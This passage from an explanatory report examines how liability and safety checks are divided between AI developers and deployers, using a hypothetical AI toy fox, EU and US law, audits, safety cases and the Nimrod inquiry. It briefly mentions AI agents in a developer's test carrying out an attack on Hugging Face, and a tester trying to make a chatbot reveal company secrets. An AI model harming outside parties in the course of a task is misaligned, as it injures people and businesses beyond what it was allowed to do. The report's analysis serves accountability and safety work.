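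The two companies could improve on this with a contract. If the toymaker paid the developer £20,000 to fix the model, each would be £10,000 better off. Tsoy's finding that the division of liability makes no difference depends on such contracts, which a small toymaker can rarely negotiate. The toymaker may also be unable to check whether the developer has done the work.

If the toymaker is worth only £20,000, it can't lose more than that, so it won't spend £30,000. The developer still expects to lose only £5,000, so it doesn't act either. The harm occurs, and the family can collect at most £25,000 for a £100,000 injury.

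*Joint and several liability* changes this result by letting an injured person claim the whole loss from any one of the parties responsible, which must then try to recover the others' shares. The developer would pay the family £100,000 and could recover only £20,000 from the toymaker. To avoid the remaining £80,000 loss, it would spend the £10,000 on prevention.

| How the loss falls | Developer can lose | Toymaker can lose | Who acts | Total cost |
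|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 95%, toymaker can pay | £5,000 | £95,000 | Toymaker | £30,000 |
| 5% and 95%, toymaker has £20,000 | £5,000 | £20,000 | Nobody | £100,000 |
| The same, with joint and several liability | £80,000 | £20,000 | Developer | £10,000 |
| 50% each, both can pay | £50,000 | £50,000 | Uncertain | £10,000 to £100,000 |
| 75% and 25%, both can pay | £75,000 | £25,000 | Developer | £10,000 |

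Joint and several liability solves the problem of a company that cannot pay its share, but it doesn't correct a bad division of liability between solvent companies. If the toymaker had £95,000, the developer would recover that amount from it and again lose only £5,000. The toymaker would then build the expensive filter, as before.

An equal division brings back the volunteer's dilemma, with £50,000 at stake for each company. If neither knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which the developer fails to act 60 per cent of the time and the toymaker 20 per cent, so nobody acts in 12 per cent of cases. One company is sure to act if the developer's share is below 10 per cent or above 70 per cent. Below 10 per cent, the developer has less than £10,000 at stake, so the toymaker acts. Above 70 per cent, the toymaker has less than £30,000 at stake, so the developer acts, at a third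 of what it would cost the toymaker.

A judge would struggle to set these shares, since real companies don't know their costs so exactly and have reason to exaggerate them in court. The least-cost avoider also varies with the danger. The developer may be able to improve a filter most cheaply, but the toymaker can tell the model that it is talking to a five-year-old for almost nothing. Preventing some harms, such as leaks of the children's recordings, takes care from both companies, and a court then has to set a standard for each, as Varian showed.

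Liability also fails if even the least-cost avoider can't pay, as with the company worth $50 million that could cause a $5 billion disaster. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argues that liability works well where companies know more about their risks than officials do, and that it costs little to run because courts get involved only when something goes wrong. He argues that regulation works better where companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

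By this reasoning, the Trump administration's preference is most convincing for ordinary injuries from identifiable products. It is much less so for the catastrophes that prompted Amodei's proposals, because the developer might be bankrupt and victims might be unable to prove whose model was responsible. Compulsory insurance could cover some of these losses, but few insurers could pay for the largest disasters.

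### Developers, deployers or both

The economic example favours placing responsibility on the developer because its safeguard is cheaper. There are more general reasons to expect the same result in other cases. Developers make the main decisions about a model and know things about it that nobody else does, according to public comments collected by the American agency NTIA and reported in its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). One improvement to a model can also protect every product built on it. If 1,000 companies each needed a £30,000 filter to match the developer's £10,000 fix, they would spend £30 million between them. Developers also tend to have more money to compensate victims.

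The main objection is that the developer does not control how others use its model. Reed and colleagues argue that putting the whole burden on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. The developer might then refuse to serve any toymaker, even a careful one. If the developer paid for everything, the toymaker would also have no financial reason to add the free note about the child's age.

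Placing liability on deployers, such as the toymaker, puts it closer to the decisions that turn a general model into a particular product. In a comment that NTIA cites, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that regulators should focus on deployers because deployers make the most important decisions about an algorithm's effects. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about regulation in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code, and these uses have little in common except technical properties such as the model's size. Rules for the model therefore tend to be broad but shallow, so Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and their effects.

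Deployers that are liable can also put pressure on developers by buying only from those that share their test results. But this works only if they have a choice of supplier and can judge the results. Many deployers are small, can't inspect the model and could not pay for a serious injury. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software companies have sometimes shifted the job of managing risk to their users, which weakens protection when those users lack practical control. A rule that makes only the deployer liable could do the same in AI. (A safety floor for deployers alone can even reduce total safety, as Laufer and colleagues' model showed.)

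NTIA favours holding developers and deployers accountable according to their roles, with developers passing information about intended uses down the supply chain and deployers reporting actual effects back up. Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the organisation that uses the AI in a regulated activity, such as a bank. They would also hold suppliers responsible according to each one's knowledge, control, ability to prevent harm and contribution to the risk. Dividing responsibility suits supply chains better than assigning it all to one party.

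Shared liability can leave each party unsure of its duty until a court rules. As the equal split in the example shows, uncertain companies may both wait, and after an accident they may spend years blaming each other while the family pays its own bills. Clear duties for each company would reduce the waiting, and joint and several liability would let the family collect before the companies argue over who owes what. That combination seems the best of the three, though it is hard on a solvent company that did little wrong but has to pay a bankrupt partner's share.

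### Europe's two liability directives

The EU has come close to that combination for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

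If the fox poisoned a child, the family could claim against the toymaker and, if the model itself was a defective component, against the developer. If both are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, and neither can contract out of its liability to the family. The developer's terms of service could still affect which company ultimately pays.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It does not cover a company's business losses or discrimination by a recruitment program. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a toymaker that built such software into the fox could be liable for the resulting defect.

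In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help with some of the remaining claims, those in which a victim has to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Victims not covered by the product directive now depend on national laws, which differ between countries.

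The incidents of 2026 have revived the argument. Uuk told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, see gaps in the law when developers' experiments harm people or businesses. For example, a law on injuries from products already on sale would have been little help after the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim was a company and OpenAI's agents were in a test. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has maintained that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with autonomous agents. But the Act gives victims no right to sue under it, so they would need another law to recover their losses.

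### What American courts have left open

American law is less settled. There are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes damage or how careful its developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it is also unclear whether users share responsibility for what they instruct a model to do. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may resolve some of these questions, but it is a public action for nuisance and unfair business practices, so it may not determine how a developer and a deployer should divide a victim's losses.

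In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue product-liability claims over the app's design, as well as a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether either company was at fault and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

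Under general American product law, the maker of a component is usually liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product that was defective as a result. An AI developer that works closely with a toymaker to make a toy safe might therefore face more liability than one that provides an API key without asking what it is for. Courts could avoid this by treating a failure to ask as carelessness when the developer could easily have found out that its customer made toys for small children.

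State laws also differ on what happens when one party can't pay. Many states have limited or abolished joint and several liability, so that each defendant pays only its own share. In the Florida verdict against Tesla, for example, the company owed about $43 million in compensatory damages for its 33 per cent of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have sought the full $129 million or so from Tesla.

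## How parties can check each other's safeguards

A court can make a company pay after a child is harmed, but the companies behind the toy fox could find many of the gaps in its protection before anyone buys it. They would have to check each other's safeguards as well as their own. In hiring software, for example, every company involved can claim to follow the rules while the whole system discriminates, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026).

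### Three fair parts and an unfair whole

An employer might screen applicants with a CV-reading program from one company, a ranking program from another and its own cut-off score. Each may rest on a different idea of fairness. The CV reader may ignore race and sex, while the ranking program may aim to recommend equal shares of each group. The employer may follow the American "four-fifths rule", under which it is a warning sign if a group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate.

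Even if the companies agreed on one definition, somebody would still have to combine their test results to see the overall disparity. Suppose each of the three stages passes women at 85 per cent of the rate at which it passes men. Each company satisfies the four-fifths rule at its own stage, but women get through all three at only 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 61 per cent, of the men's rate.

This discrimination is also difficult to correct. The employer is usually responsible for it but can't change its suppliers' programs, and the suppliers can't change the employer's cut-off. New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to get a bias audit every year, but a supplier can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5 per cent of employers had posted the required reports, though the law may not have covered all the others. Their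 paper reviews research and laws, so it explains how a system of compliant parts can discriminate but doesn't measure how many such systems do. They propose testing the components separately and together at least every quarter.

### A hazard table for the toy fox

The toymaker can look for similar gaps by listing, for each hazard, the layer it relies on, the evidence that the layer works and what happens if that layer fails. Suppose it makes this list a month before launch and includes only what it can support with a document or a test.

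| Hazard | Layer relied on | Evidence that it works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fox tells a child to swallow medicine | The developer's filter | (empty) | A parent may overhear, perhaps too late |
| The fox talks about sex in a long conversation | The toymaker's filter | Staff held 40 hour-long conversations without a bad answer | A parent may overhear and switch it off |
| Someone steals recordings of children | The speech company's security | An auditor's report, 14 months old | The speech company must tell the toymaker within three days |
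| The developer changes the model and the answers get worse | The developer's warning of changes | (empty) | (empty) |

Three entries are empty. The toymaker had assumed the developer's filter covered medical advice, but nobody had asked. It had also assumed the developer would warn it about changes, but the terms of service don't require a warning, and the toymaker has no other way to notice them. The remaining entries need checking too, because the auditor's report may be out of date and the staff who talked to the fox for an hour were adults. The table also leaves out any hazard nobody thought of, which is a good reason to show it to parents and nursery staff.

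Both rows with empty entries depend on the developer. This fits the view of Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), who think accountability most often breaks down between the application and the model, because a deployer has no authority over the developer. The deployer can only choose another model, negotiate terms or rely on regulation. Their paper, *LAAF*, reviews 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications and combines the results into a framework with four levels: the model, the application built on it, human review, and governance, which includes audits and compensation. For each level, the framework names who must answer for it and what records they should hold.

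Nobody has tested the proposed framework in a real deployment. It also assumes that a person reviews each answer before anyone acts on it, which suits a doctor reading a summary better than a child listening to an AI fox character. Where no one reviews the answers, Chaturvedi and colleagues would rely more on software that declines to answer when unsure, and on monitoring afterwards.

### Naming an owner in the contract

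A contract can make one party responsible for each hazard and give the other the right to check its work. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) recommends clauses on a system's known limits, test results, audit rights, model updates, subcontractors, incidents and record-keeping. The fox's developer might promise two weeks' notice of any change to the model and name an engineer responsible for the medical filter. Naming a safety lead helped teams of AI agents, though that lead could also change the code. Sharma and Molamohammadi would have the contract specify who repairs which kind of fault, by when and at whose expense. Otherwise, two companies could agree on what went wrong and still not fix it.

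Both companies pay for lawyers, and the developer also pays to keep its promises. A signed clause records the developer's promise to send warnings, but the toymaker will not know whether they arrive until the developer next changes the model. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and it cannot release them from roles the AI Act gives them.

Small companies often can't negotiate. Standard clauses could help, and the AI Act encourages the EU's AI Office to recommend some. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) points to two existing sets: one drafted by a group working on public purchasing, with the European Commission's support, and one from the Society for Computers & Law. A toymaker can copy these clauses for free, but it still has to persuade the developer to accept them.

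If the developer refuses to promise any warning, the toymaker can automatically test the fox's software every night with the same few hundred questions. It would then usually discover a harmful change within a day, at least on the subjects the questions cover. It could fill the last empty entry by preparing a fallback, such as having the fox play only recorded stories until staff have found the fault.

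### Testing the finished toy

Testing the fox itself can fill the empty entry for medicine. Fifty questions would be a start, but a fox that fails on 1 per cent of such questions would still have a 61 per cent chance of answering all fifty safely. Three hundred safe answers in a row are much stronger evidence, because the same fox would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of giving them. At two minutes a question, the 300-question test takes ten hours. It is informative only if the questions resemble what small children really say, including how they mumble.

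Tests of finished toys have found faults. In its tests of AI toys, Common Sense Media (2026) judged 27 per cent of outputs inappropriate for children, although every toy had some protection around sensitive topics.

Singapore has tried independent product testing on a larger scale. In a pilot that began in February 2025, 17 organisations that built or deployed AI applications worked with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) explains that an outside firm had to test each application, not just the model inside it. One firm used a hospital's past records to test software that summarises medical reports, and another tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal company secrets. The testers seldom used standard benchmarks except to look for harmful content. Nobody had the right test data ready, and the work needed human experts at every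 stage.

The pilot shows that such testing is practical in about ten industries. The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so it can't show how many faults the testers found or whether the products became safer. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes how the scheme has continued since July 2025. A deployer would normally pay for such a test, though a shop could insist on one before stocking the fox.

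Testing a finished product may reveal a bad answer without revealing its cause. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* therefore argues that evaluators should study the "cascade", the way each component's output changes what the next one does. In its hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a response to a crisis, so a moment of stress leads to a formal report. Someone who tested only the language model would miss the problem, because the model responded sensibly to its input, while someone who tested only the finished chatbot would see the overreaction but might blame the wrong component.

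For the fox, the toymaker would record what the child said, what the speech software transcribed, what the model received and replied, and what each filter did. If the child said "tablets" and the model received "sweets", the toymaker would know to fix the speech software. Neumann and Singh suggest directions for research but have not run a trial. Part of the idea is already in use, since the Singapore report advises testing intermediate steps as well as final outputs.

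### Reports from an outside auditor

A cloud company with thousands of customers can't let each of them inspect its data centres, so it pays an outside auditor to examine its controls and gives customers the report. A common American report is SOC 2, whose "Type II" version covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. These reports usually also list the controls that customers must operate themselves, so the division of responsibility is in writing.

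In *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (Security Boulevard), Wickey Wang proposes similar reports for AI. Model developers, companies that build products on the models, businesses that use those products and the teams that set them up would each have to show evidence of their own controls. Cloud reports are long established, but the AI version is only a proposal. The speech company's report in the hazard table is of the established kind. It can support a claim about the security of the recordings, but it doesn't cover how often the software mishears a five-year-old.

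Sharing one audit report is much cheaper than having every customer carry out its own inspection. If an audit costs a developer £60,000 and it has 2,000 customers, that is £30 per customer. If each customer paid £5,000 for its own inspection, they would spend £10 million in total.

The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, which weakens the check. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (IANS Research, March 2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's allegations that Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, fabricated evidence for SOC 2 reports and sent its customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper checks. Delve denied this, saying that its materials were standard templates and that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions. If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies may have security reports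 that do not reflect their real controls, and their own customers may have relied on those reports. The toymaker should at least find out who the auditor was, what it tested and which failures it found.

### Safety cases that list their assumptions

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a technology is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* explains that making a safety case is more demanding than following a technical standard, because the company has to show that it has understood the relevant risks and dealt with them.

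A safety case can also record what a company assumes about others. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a tree in which a claim rests on several conditions, each with a party that must supply evidence and a party that is responsible if the condition fails. The claim that the fox will not tell a child to swallow medicine might rest on three conditions. The speech software must recognise the word "tablets", the toymaker's software must signal to the model that a child is speaking, and the developer's filter must cover medicine. If the developer changes its filter, the toymaker can see at once which claim has lost part of its support.

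England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried an approach with two safety cases, and the law requires both. The manufacturer of a digital health tool writes one about the product, and every customer can reuse it. Each hospital or other organisation that uses the tool writes its own about the risks in its setting, with help from specially trained clinical staff. This division is sensible, and each side pays to assess the part it knows best.

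But most organisations have not done the work. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) uses freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, of which 178 provided figures covering 14,747 instances of digital tools in use. Among the instances for which organisations reported on safety cases, 17.3 per cent had both safety cases and 70.1 per cent had no documented assurance. The study did not measure harm to patients, and a tool without these documents may still be safe. But no central body monitors compliance, so patients who assume that somebody has checked the software will often be wrong.

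### Incident reports in both directions

Suppose a fault in the developer's model causes one frightening answer a year in each of 50 toymakers' products. Each toymaker sees a single odd event and may dismiss it. If all 50 report it, the developer can see the pattern and look for a common cause. The developer also needs to pass reports on to toymakers, so that when one discovers that a filter weakens in long conversations, the other 49 are warned.

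The law requires some of this sharing, and under one of the NHS standards, manufacturers should deal with risks that users report to them. Without such sharing, companies can end up investigating the same incident separately, as the two companies did for days in the case of the attack on Hugging Face.

A fault report is of little use if nobody can reconstruct what happened. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observe that businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, instructions or settings that produced a particular result. The toymaker should store those details with each answer. They take up little space and, unlike the audio, do not contain a child's voice. The toymaker may still hesitate to report a fault for fear of losing its account, so the developer could promise not to close accounts over problems that customers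 report promptly and fix.

### Secrecy, cost and paperwork

Companies may object that their safeguards are trade secrets. Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason that knowledge of risks isn't passed down supply chains. Neumann and Singh accept that publishing a model's safety instructions could help people get around them, so they suggest controlled disclosure instead. The toymaker only needs to know how often the developer's filter missed medical questions from small children, not how the filter works. An auditor could examine the details in confidence and pass on that figure. Suppliers in New York have a right to refuse audits altogether, which goes much further than protecting secrets requires.

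Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* asks toy companies to publish the answers they give two American senators about their safeguards.

Small deployers can fairly object that they can't afford a full safety case for every minor feature. They can reuse a developer's audit report, share tests with other toymakers and concentrate on the hazards that could injure someone. But the 300 medical questions take ten hours, and even a small company should complete them before selling a talking toy to five-year-olds.

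The most serious objection is that paperwork can make people less careful. In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the manufacturer took four years to write it without involving the crews and engineers at the aircraft's base, and that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

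The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open", including the one that caused the fire. BAE gave the impression at handover meetings that it had completed the task properly, according to the inquiry's findings as reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the inquiry also found a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to look for open hazards in a long document.

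Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and writing them in-house with major involvement from the people who operate and maintain the equipment. The toymaker's table fits on one page, and a nursery worker could help write it. But the Nimrod's paperwork also recorded its gaps and the aircraft kept flying, so the toymaker could give one manager the power to hold back the first shipment until the company has filled every entry. It could also ask someone who did not write the table to check the evidence.
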